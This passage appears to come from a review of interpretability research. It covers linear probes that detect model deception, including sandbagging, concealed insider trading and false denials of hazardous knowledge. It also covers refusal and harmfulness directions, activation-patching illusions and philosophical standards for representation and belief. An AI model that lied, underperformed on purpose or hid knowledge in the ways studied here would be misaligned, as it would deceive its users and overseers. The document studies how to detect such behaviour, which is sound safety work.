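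The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to 0.50 at a drift setting of σ = 0.028, and it stayed near chance for larger drifts. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator without freshly labelled comments might not notice the failure.

Sahoo and colleagues also compared the geometry of two models.

| Measure | Qwen 0.6B, base | Qwen 4B, instruction-tuned |
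| --- | --- | --- |
| Silhouette score | 0.245 | 0.198 |
| Fisher ratio | 4.23 | 3.12 |
| Class overlap | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| Fall in AUROC at maximum drift | 39.2% | 41.2% |

Class overlap is the share of comments closer to the other class's average than to their own. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning because the models also differ in size. The silhouette score and Fisher ratio are also hard to reconcile. With variances averaged over 896 dimensions, a Fisher ratio of 4.23 means the gap between the classes adds only about 0.5% to the average squared distance between comments. The silhouette score should then be around 0.002, unless one class is much more spread out than the other.

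These measures come from the training activations before any drift, so they can't show what drift did to the classes. A pure rotation would leave every distance, and hence the silhouette score, unchanged, but a frozen classifier could drop to chance while a retrained one did as well as before. The frozen classifier's failure would be a good reason to retrain the detector after each update, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had stopped representing toxicity.

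The size of the collapse also needs confirmation. Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1°. By their formula, the noise in 896 dimensions has a length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which turns an activation of length 1 by about 31°. Even so, they estimate that a typical score is 1 from the boundary and that the noise in it is 0.6, so about 95% of comments with typical scores should stay on the correct side. Adding a fixed vector should shift all scores almost equally, which could ruin accuracy but would barely change the AUROC. Yet the AUROC also fell to about chance in that test, so the code may differ from the description. Running the same comments through two real versions of a model would be a better test.

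### Probes for deception

Researchers usually say that a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and they infer its belief from its answers when it has no reason to lie. Much recent work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They had a model say simple factual statements, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two instructions using activations at the statement's tokens.

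*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. It transferred from a very simple contrast to much more complicated behaviour. But it also flagged some completely honest answers, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B and ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. AUROC averaged only 0.689 and ranged from 0.984 where the model had to convince someone of a falsehood to 0.374 for some lies under pressure. Probes trained and tested within one set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the low average doesn't mean the answers were hard to tell apart.

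The wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes. With the best instruction for each set, such as one about concealment or one about lying under pressure, the average rose to 0.797. But Natarajan and colleagues picked these instructions after seeing the results, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. The best single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721.

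### Transfer between types of lie

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested transfer between types of lie more directly. They trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration as well as standard examples, then tested them on four sets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by models. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral Small 3.1 at 20% and 66% of the model's depth. The last column gives the extra training lies that worked best at each depth.

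| The model's lie | Trained on other lies, 20% | Trained on other lies, 66% | Trained on the same set, 66% | Best extra training lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | exaggeration; fabrication |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | none; none |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 | fabrication; omission |
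| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 | omission; omission |

Averaged over both depths, the probe trained on other lies scored 0.47 and the one trained on the same set scored 0.93. The second probe also used different activations, taken just after the question "Was your last response deceptive?". A probe that used those activations but was trained on other lies scored only 0.41, so the gap comes from the training data. Mixing all three types of lie never gave the best result. Moustafa and colleagues did not test for statistical significance, so the rankings of lie types may be partly noise.

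They interpret the AUROC of 0.13 as a sign that the model's representation of direct fabrication is inverted when the model falsely denies hazardous knowledge. The wording of the replies offers a simpler explanation. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, counted the replies in the equivalent set for Llama 3.3 70B. Of 139 lies, 125 denied knowing the answer, compared with 135 of 2,000 honest replies. Labeling a reply a lie whenever it denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that scored "I do not know" as honest would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.08, even if the model's representation were not inverted.

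### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on honest and deceptive instructions at Llama's middle layer. It had an AUROC of 0.936 on denials of hazardous knowledge, but it caught none of the 139 lies when the threshold was set to allow 1% false positives on answers to *ordinary* instructions. The AUROC is also less impressive than it looks, since 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.926.

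To hold wording fixed, the comparison used only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest denials. The directions tested on these replies came from role-play, and each was the average activation for deceptive characters minus the average for honest ones. The three main versions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, while the best 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733.

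A direction for knowledge did better. Al Zami and colleagues took questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details of real places, and put the same denial after each, so that it was a lie only after the answerable questions. The difference between the two groups' average activations separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral. It was barely better than random directions on Qwen and no better on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials answer different questions, so the direction may partly detect the kind of question. The instruction-trained probe scored 0.779 on Llama's identical replies, about the same as the knowledge direction.

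### Is there a single deception direction?

Poor transfer shows that a probe relies on something specific to the lies it was trained on, but a shared deception direction could still exist. On Llama, Al Zami and colleagues' probes averaged 0.983 on the kind of data they were trained on and 0.732 on the other kinds. Suppose every type of lie moves activations by 1.6 standard deviations along a shared direction and by 2.5 along a direction of its own. A difference-of-means probe trained on one type then has an AUROC of 0.98 on that type and 0.73 on any other, although the shared direction alone would score 0.87 on every type.

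In this model, training on five types should raise the AUROC on a sixth to about 0.82, because the directions specific to each type partly average out. Al Zami and colleagues obtained 0.850 when they trained on five sets and tested on the remaining one. But the model can't explain why 6 of their 30 tests on sets not used for training fell below chance. A below-chance score requires a feature that accompanies lying in one set and honesty in another, as the phrase "I do not know" can.

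A shared direction needn't represent deception either. One of the role-play directions transferred at 0.916 on Llama, but the same construction failed on Qwen. Excluding the denials of hazardous knowledge, the best transfer on Llama (0.936) came from a contrast between flattering and non-flattering characters, none of them deceptive. Steering was also inconclusive. In 27 scenarios where the model had a reason to hide a fact, adding the role-play direction lowered its disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions had no such effect. But the answers also took on the deceptive characters' manner of speaking, which may be what lowered the score.

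Good transfer across topics can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history perfectly. But each topic had only 12 facts, and all the lies shared a template, so the probe may have learned the template. A test has to vary the template to rule this out, just as tests for evaluation awareness have to vary the format.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this for eight published probes for truth, lies and deception. They wrote three sets of prompts in which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it:

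- *Likelihood:* earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- *Persona belief:* the model plays a character who privately believes something false.
- *Compliance:* the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, "(13)" is true and "[11]" is false.

Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three. Its success on the compliance test is unsurprising, since its training data already separated truth from compliance. Its success on the other two is better evidence that some linear direction still follows truth when truth is separated from the properties tested here.

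### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a probe trained on typical examples could learn either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 by using harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

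Zhao and colleagues compared each exception, either a harmful instruction the model accepted or a harmless one it refused, with the clusters formed by the typical cases. At the last token of the user's instruction, the exceptions grouped by whether they were harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions between clusters at these two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Activations can differ between positions for other reasons, so the low similarity alone doesn't prove that the model has two concepts.

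Steering provides better evidence. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so refusal rates couldn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

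The change to "Certainly" is the more informative result, because a direction that only promoted refusal would push the model towards "No". The harmfulness direction must therefore do something else. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement, because "No" is itself a typical refusal word. Adding the refusal direction also produced "No" on harmful instructions, which is consistent with the direction affecting how the reply is worded.

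*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that the harmfulness direction may vary between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. So a probe that transfers well between categories could be detecting refusal. A follow-up on the open model Olmo 3, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, found that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining modestly steered the finished chat model in the expected way. Directions from later training stages had much stronger effects.

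These results make harmful-prompt detectors such as Geometry-Lite harder to interpret. Its probes read the last token of the prompt, where activations may reflect the coming refusal more than the harm. Testing it separately on harmful prompts that the model accepts and harmless prompts that the model refuses would show whether it detects harm or refusal.

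## Published standards for saying that a model represents something

A detector of harmful prompts can be useful whatever the model represents. But the claim that a model registers harm, or knows that it is lying, needs a standard for "represents", and philosophers have proposed several. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from the explanations researchers want to give. Suppose BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to take a word for a verb. Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a set of activations represents a property:

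- *Information:* the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use:* the model uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation:* an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical first condition and closely related versions of the second, but rejects the third.

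### The case for decodability

Harding's first condition amounts to decodability. Some probe must predict the property on new examples with a loss below a chosen threshold.

There is a good case for requiring only decodability. Activations can't encode a property that nothing could decode from them. Someone building a monitor needs to know only that the information is present and that the monitor can read it. Whether later layers use the information is then a separate question, and the answer may depend on which behaviour the researcher tests.

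The usual objection to treating information as sufficient for representation is that information is too common. For example, smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022, *What does it mean to represent?*).

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. The best case for the dictum, they explain, is that the brain has to decode its own signals, and a neuron plausibly does this by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. A linear classifier also takes a weighted sum, so a neuron could extract any information that the classifier can.

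A linear classifier will use any difference between the conditions, including differences that the brain does not use. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of visual motion. Most cells in the brain area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet one study reports a decoding accuracy of 86% from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. The likely cause is a bias in the responses of early visual areas that has little to do with how they encode motion. Decoding can also fail when the information is present. In macaques, classifiers could not decode face identity from scans of certain areas, although single-cell recordings showed that those areas strongly represent it.

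Part of this problem is specific to brain scans, which divide the brain into blocks too coarse to resolve many of its signals. A researcher studying a language model has the exact numbers the next layer receives. But a linear probe can still pick up differences the model doesn't use, and it can decode information in a format other than the one the model uses. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded a binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, because each format maps systematically onto the other. Similarly, the nonlinear Othello probes could read "black" and "white" from a model that stored "mine" and "yours".

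### The case for geometry

The retina's output already contains all the visual information the brain can act on. Later stages of vision can't add to it, but they can rearrange it into a form that other neurons can easily read. Ritchie and colleagues quote this argument from the neuroscientist David Cox. It is the best reason to study representational geometry, since a model's later layers may be able to read only information that is suitably arranged.

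*DirectProbe* (2021) avoids the choices that training a probe requires by measuring the regions that differently labelled examples occupy. When these regions are farther apart, more classifiers can separate them, and a classifier is easier to learn.

A usable arrangement doesn't have to be visible in the overall geometry, though, as the Gaussian clouds showed. Ease of learning matters most for a classifier that hasn't been trained yet, such as one a developer plans to add, not for the trained layers of a finished model.

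Ritchie and colleagues recommend using geometry to predict behaviour. One approach is to ask people how similar they find various pictures and compare their answers with the distances between patterns of brain activity. Another is to measure how far the brain activity lies from a classifier's boundary. In two studies, people categorised objects faster when that distance was greater, as a standard psychological model of decisions predicts.

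Ritchie and colleagues accept that a brain area can predict behaviour without driving it, but they think such a psychological model makes the inference stronger. The evidence is still correlational. Suppose the brain holds two copies of some information and uses only one. If both copies are weak on the same trials, distances in the unused copy will predict reaction times just as well. In a neural network, researchers can change one copy at a time and see which one affects the output.

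### How to test for use

Barez and colleagues group probing with post-hoc analyses and discuss it separately from mechanistic methods, which relate a model's internal workings to its behaviour. Harding's second condition uses probes to check an intervention, which connects the two approaches.

The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers decode a property. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for them, counting only probes that the later layers could plausibly resemble. For example, one might require a probe to be linear and no larger than necessary. A researcher then edits the activation so that

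- every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, and
- plausible probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before.

These conditions resemble the completeness and specificity that Canby and colleagues measured in BERT. If the model's output then gets worse "in an expected way", the model was using the information.

An edit should change the model's output in the expected way, not just make it worse. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit removes information about whether the subject is singular, "is" and "are" should each end up at about 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular, and the edit has probably changed the tense instead.

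Iterative nullspace projection is poorly suited to this test because it does not protect other properties. Harding suggests editing the activation by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the predictions of probes for other properties.

A researcher can protect only the properties they think of. If two properties nearly always occur together, it may be impossible to change one without changing the other. Harding accepts that in some of these cases there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent. "This is a test" and "this looks like a benchmark question" might be such a pair for a model that had only seen tests in benchmark format.

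*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested models against criteria drawn from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of what concepts must be. The models met several of the main criteria but failed those related to causality.

### Can an intervention create its own effect?

An edit can change behaviour by a route that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

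(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so the signal travels through h₃. Now run the network on an input of 1, choose a direction, and replace the activation's component along it with the component from a run on 5. Three different directions all change the output to 5:

| Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
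| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₃ equally | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Makelov and colleagues call the second case an interpretability illusion. The two runs differ in h₁, which can't affect the output, but have the same h₂, which can. Patching along both at once uses the difference in h₁ to change h₂, which activates a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the right completion of "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to" is "Mary". The model does this using information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues looked for this information with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the intended effect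 on the output. They applied the method to the residual stream and to the hidden activations of a feed-forward block that earlier research had found to contribute almost nothing to the task.

The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
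| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part the block's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole feed-forward activation slightly helped the model, but replacing a single direction within it removed nearly half of the preference. At least 2,304 of the block's 3,072 hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the direction in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect, as expected if the direction worked like the combination of h₁ and h₂. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction in the residual stream genuine and support this with further experiments on how the model uses it.

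Earlier research found that a small change to a model's weights can alter a fact even when the change is made in layers that don't seem to store it. The same mechanism could explain this result. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway.

### The reply to Makelov

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", arguing that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so effects like these are simply facts about how networks work. Several of these researchers had developed distributed alignment search.

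Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion would reject h₃, the correct answer in the toy network. The part of the h₃ direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch with this part alone, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears.

This result depends on not rescaling the remaining part to length 1. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, so that it replaces the activation's full component along that direction. After rescaling, the activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes the test. The illusory direction also passes, because the part of it that affects the output lies along the same line, and patching along that line always transfers the whole output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two in a network with a single output. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the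 block's output has 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. In their own study of another model, Alpaca, the interventions produced the predicted answer about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component can matter even if it rarely changes the answer alone. A failed search also wouldn't explain why one direction has a large effect when the whole activation has none.

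Makelov and colleagues mention another way to describe the result. The block may contain two signals about the names' positions that normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them. Either way, the patch shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the block normally contributes to the answer.

Harding's approach gives a better test than rejecting every edit that creates an activation the model never produces on its own. That rule would be too strict, because h₁ and h₃ are always equal in the toy network, so even the patch to h₃ creates an impossible activation, (1, 0, 5). Under Harding's approach, when an edit is meant to change a property's value, the output of every plausible probe should move towards the new value. A probe that reads h₃ is perfect on ordinary activations, but it still gives 1 after the illusory patch, so that edit fails. A probe that reads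 h₁ would also give 1 after the patch to h₃, but we can exclude that probe because the network's output ignores h₁.

The search method adds to the risk because it searches for the direction with the largest effect, even if that effect comes through a dormant pathway. Many of the steering experiments in earlier sections used differences between class averages, which don't come from such a search. They also edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions.

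### Telling a model's error from a probe's error

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya treat proneness to error as a hallmark of true representation. A representation can be active when the thing it represents is absent, and this independence also makes mistakes possible. Harding makes misrepresentation a condition for representation because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* replies that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so misrepresentation needn't be a condition. Either way, researchers still have to decide which of a model's failures are misrepresentations.

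Suppose a probe labels "waltzes" a verb in "John danced waltzes across the room". The mistake could be BERT's or the probe's, and comparing the probe with BERT's judgement of the sentence narrows down the possibilities:

| Probe's label | BERT's judgement | Possible explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | right | the probe made a mistake, or BERT didn't need this information |
| right | wrong | BERT made a mistake elsewhere, or doesn't use what the probe reads |
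| wrong | wrong | BERT misrepresented the word, or BERT and the probe made separate mistakes |

Counting the sentences where both errors occur can rule out coincidence in the last case. If BERT misjudges 1,000 of 10,000 sentences and the probe mislabels a word in 500 of the 10,000, independent errors would coincide in about 50 sentences. An overlap of 300 would suggest a connection. But an unusual sentence might mislead BERT and the probe for different reasons, so the overlap alone doesn't prove misrepresentation.

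Training several probes helps only if they make different mistakes. Truth probes trained without negated statements can all misclassify those statements in the same way, so their agreement may reflect a gap in their training data.

In Harding's test, the researcher edits the activation so that the outputs of plausible probes move towards the true label, "noun", while the outputs of probes for other properties stay about the same. If BERT had misrepresented the word, it should now give a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical. If only the probe was wrong about the word, the edit should not fix BERT's mistake.

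The edit might also help for an unrelated reason, such as making BERT more likely to classify *any* sentence as grammatical. One could check this with "Mary waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is a verb. Moving the representation of "waltzes" towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify this sentence as ungrammatical, whereas a general bias would have the opposite effect.

Activation patching has the same problem. Copying an activation from a second sentence corrects the model's representation of the first only if the model represents the second correctly, and Harding points out that the sentences alone don't guarantee that it does.

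### Conditions for belief

Economists can encourage people to answer honestly by paying them for accuracy. For example, someone who gives a claim a probability of x might receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. They then expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation that plays the role of belief. They set four requirements, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The last column of the table gives examples of how something other than belief could meet each requirement.

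| Condition | Test | What else could pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The probe is right about settled facts that the model should know | "True and easy to check online" |
| Coherence | The probe's answers to related statements fit together | Truth in an imaginary world |
| Uniformity | The same probe works across subjects | A format that all the subjects share |
| Use | Changing what the probe reads changes the model's answers appropriately | A dormant pathway |

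Accuracy is the easiest standard to measure, but researchers can measure it only on questions with settled answers. They can't use it to check a probe on string theory or free will, although they might well want to know what a model believes about these topics.

Coherence doesn't require a known answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a probe's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence too weak by itself, because other properties also satisfy it, such as "true and easily verifiable" and "believed by most Westerners".

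Harder coherence tests could rule out probes that track verifiable truth or majority belief. Nobody can easily verify that the number of stars is even, or that it is odd, so a probe that detects verifiable truths would reject both claims, although one must be true. A probe that tracks majority belief can also be incoherent. If 60% of people believe one claim, 60% believe another and only 20% believe both, the probe would accept each claim but reject their conjunction. A probe that tracks a complete and consistent alternative world, such as one in which Paris is in Italy, would pass any coherence test, so ruling it out requires testing accuracy.

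Uniformity matters partly because it helps researchers. If a model tracked truth differently in every subject, they could not use a probe trained on one subject to find out what the model believes about another. If the direction from false to true reverses between subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein count this as two ways of decoding, even if both directions lie on the same line. They saw the different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements as weak evidence against uniformity. In later results from Llama-3.1-70B, truth probes transferred to negated statements on most or all topics, which is more encouraging for uniformity.

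To illustrate the standard of use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. If researchers edit its activations so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend something else, such as the newspaper.

Testing whether a model uses a belief is harder than testing whether it uses grammatical information, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. A model can use the same true belief to tell the truth or to deceive. In lie detection, if a probe labels a statement false and the model asserts it anyway, the model may be lying, the probe may be wrong, or later layers may have ignored correct information. Harding's correction test doesn't help if the model is lying, because the model already represents the fact correctly.

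A better test might be to make the same edit under two instructions. Suppose researchers ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true and edit its activations so that it treats the statement as false. Its answer should change from "true" to "false" if it was told to answer honestly, and from "false" to "true" if it was told to answer incorrectly. An edit that only promoted one word would push both answers toward that word. The researchers would need to make the edit before the layer where the model combines the fact with the instruction.
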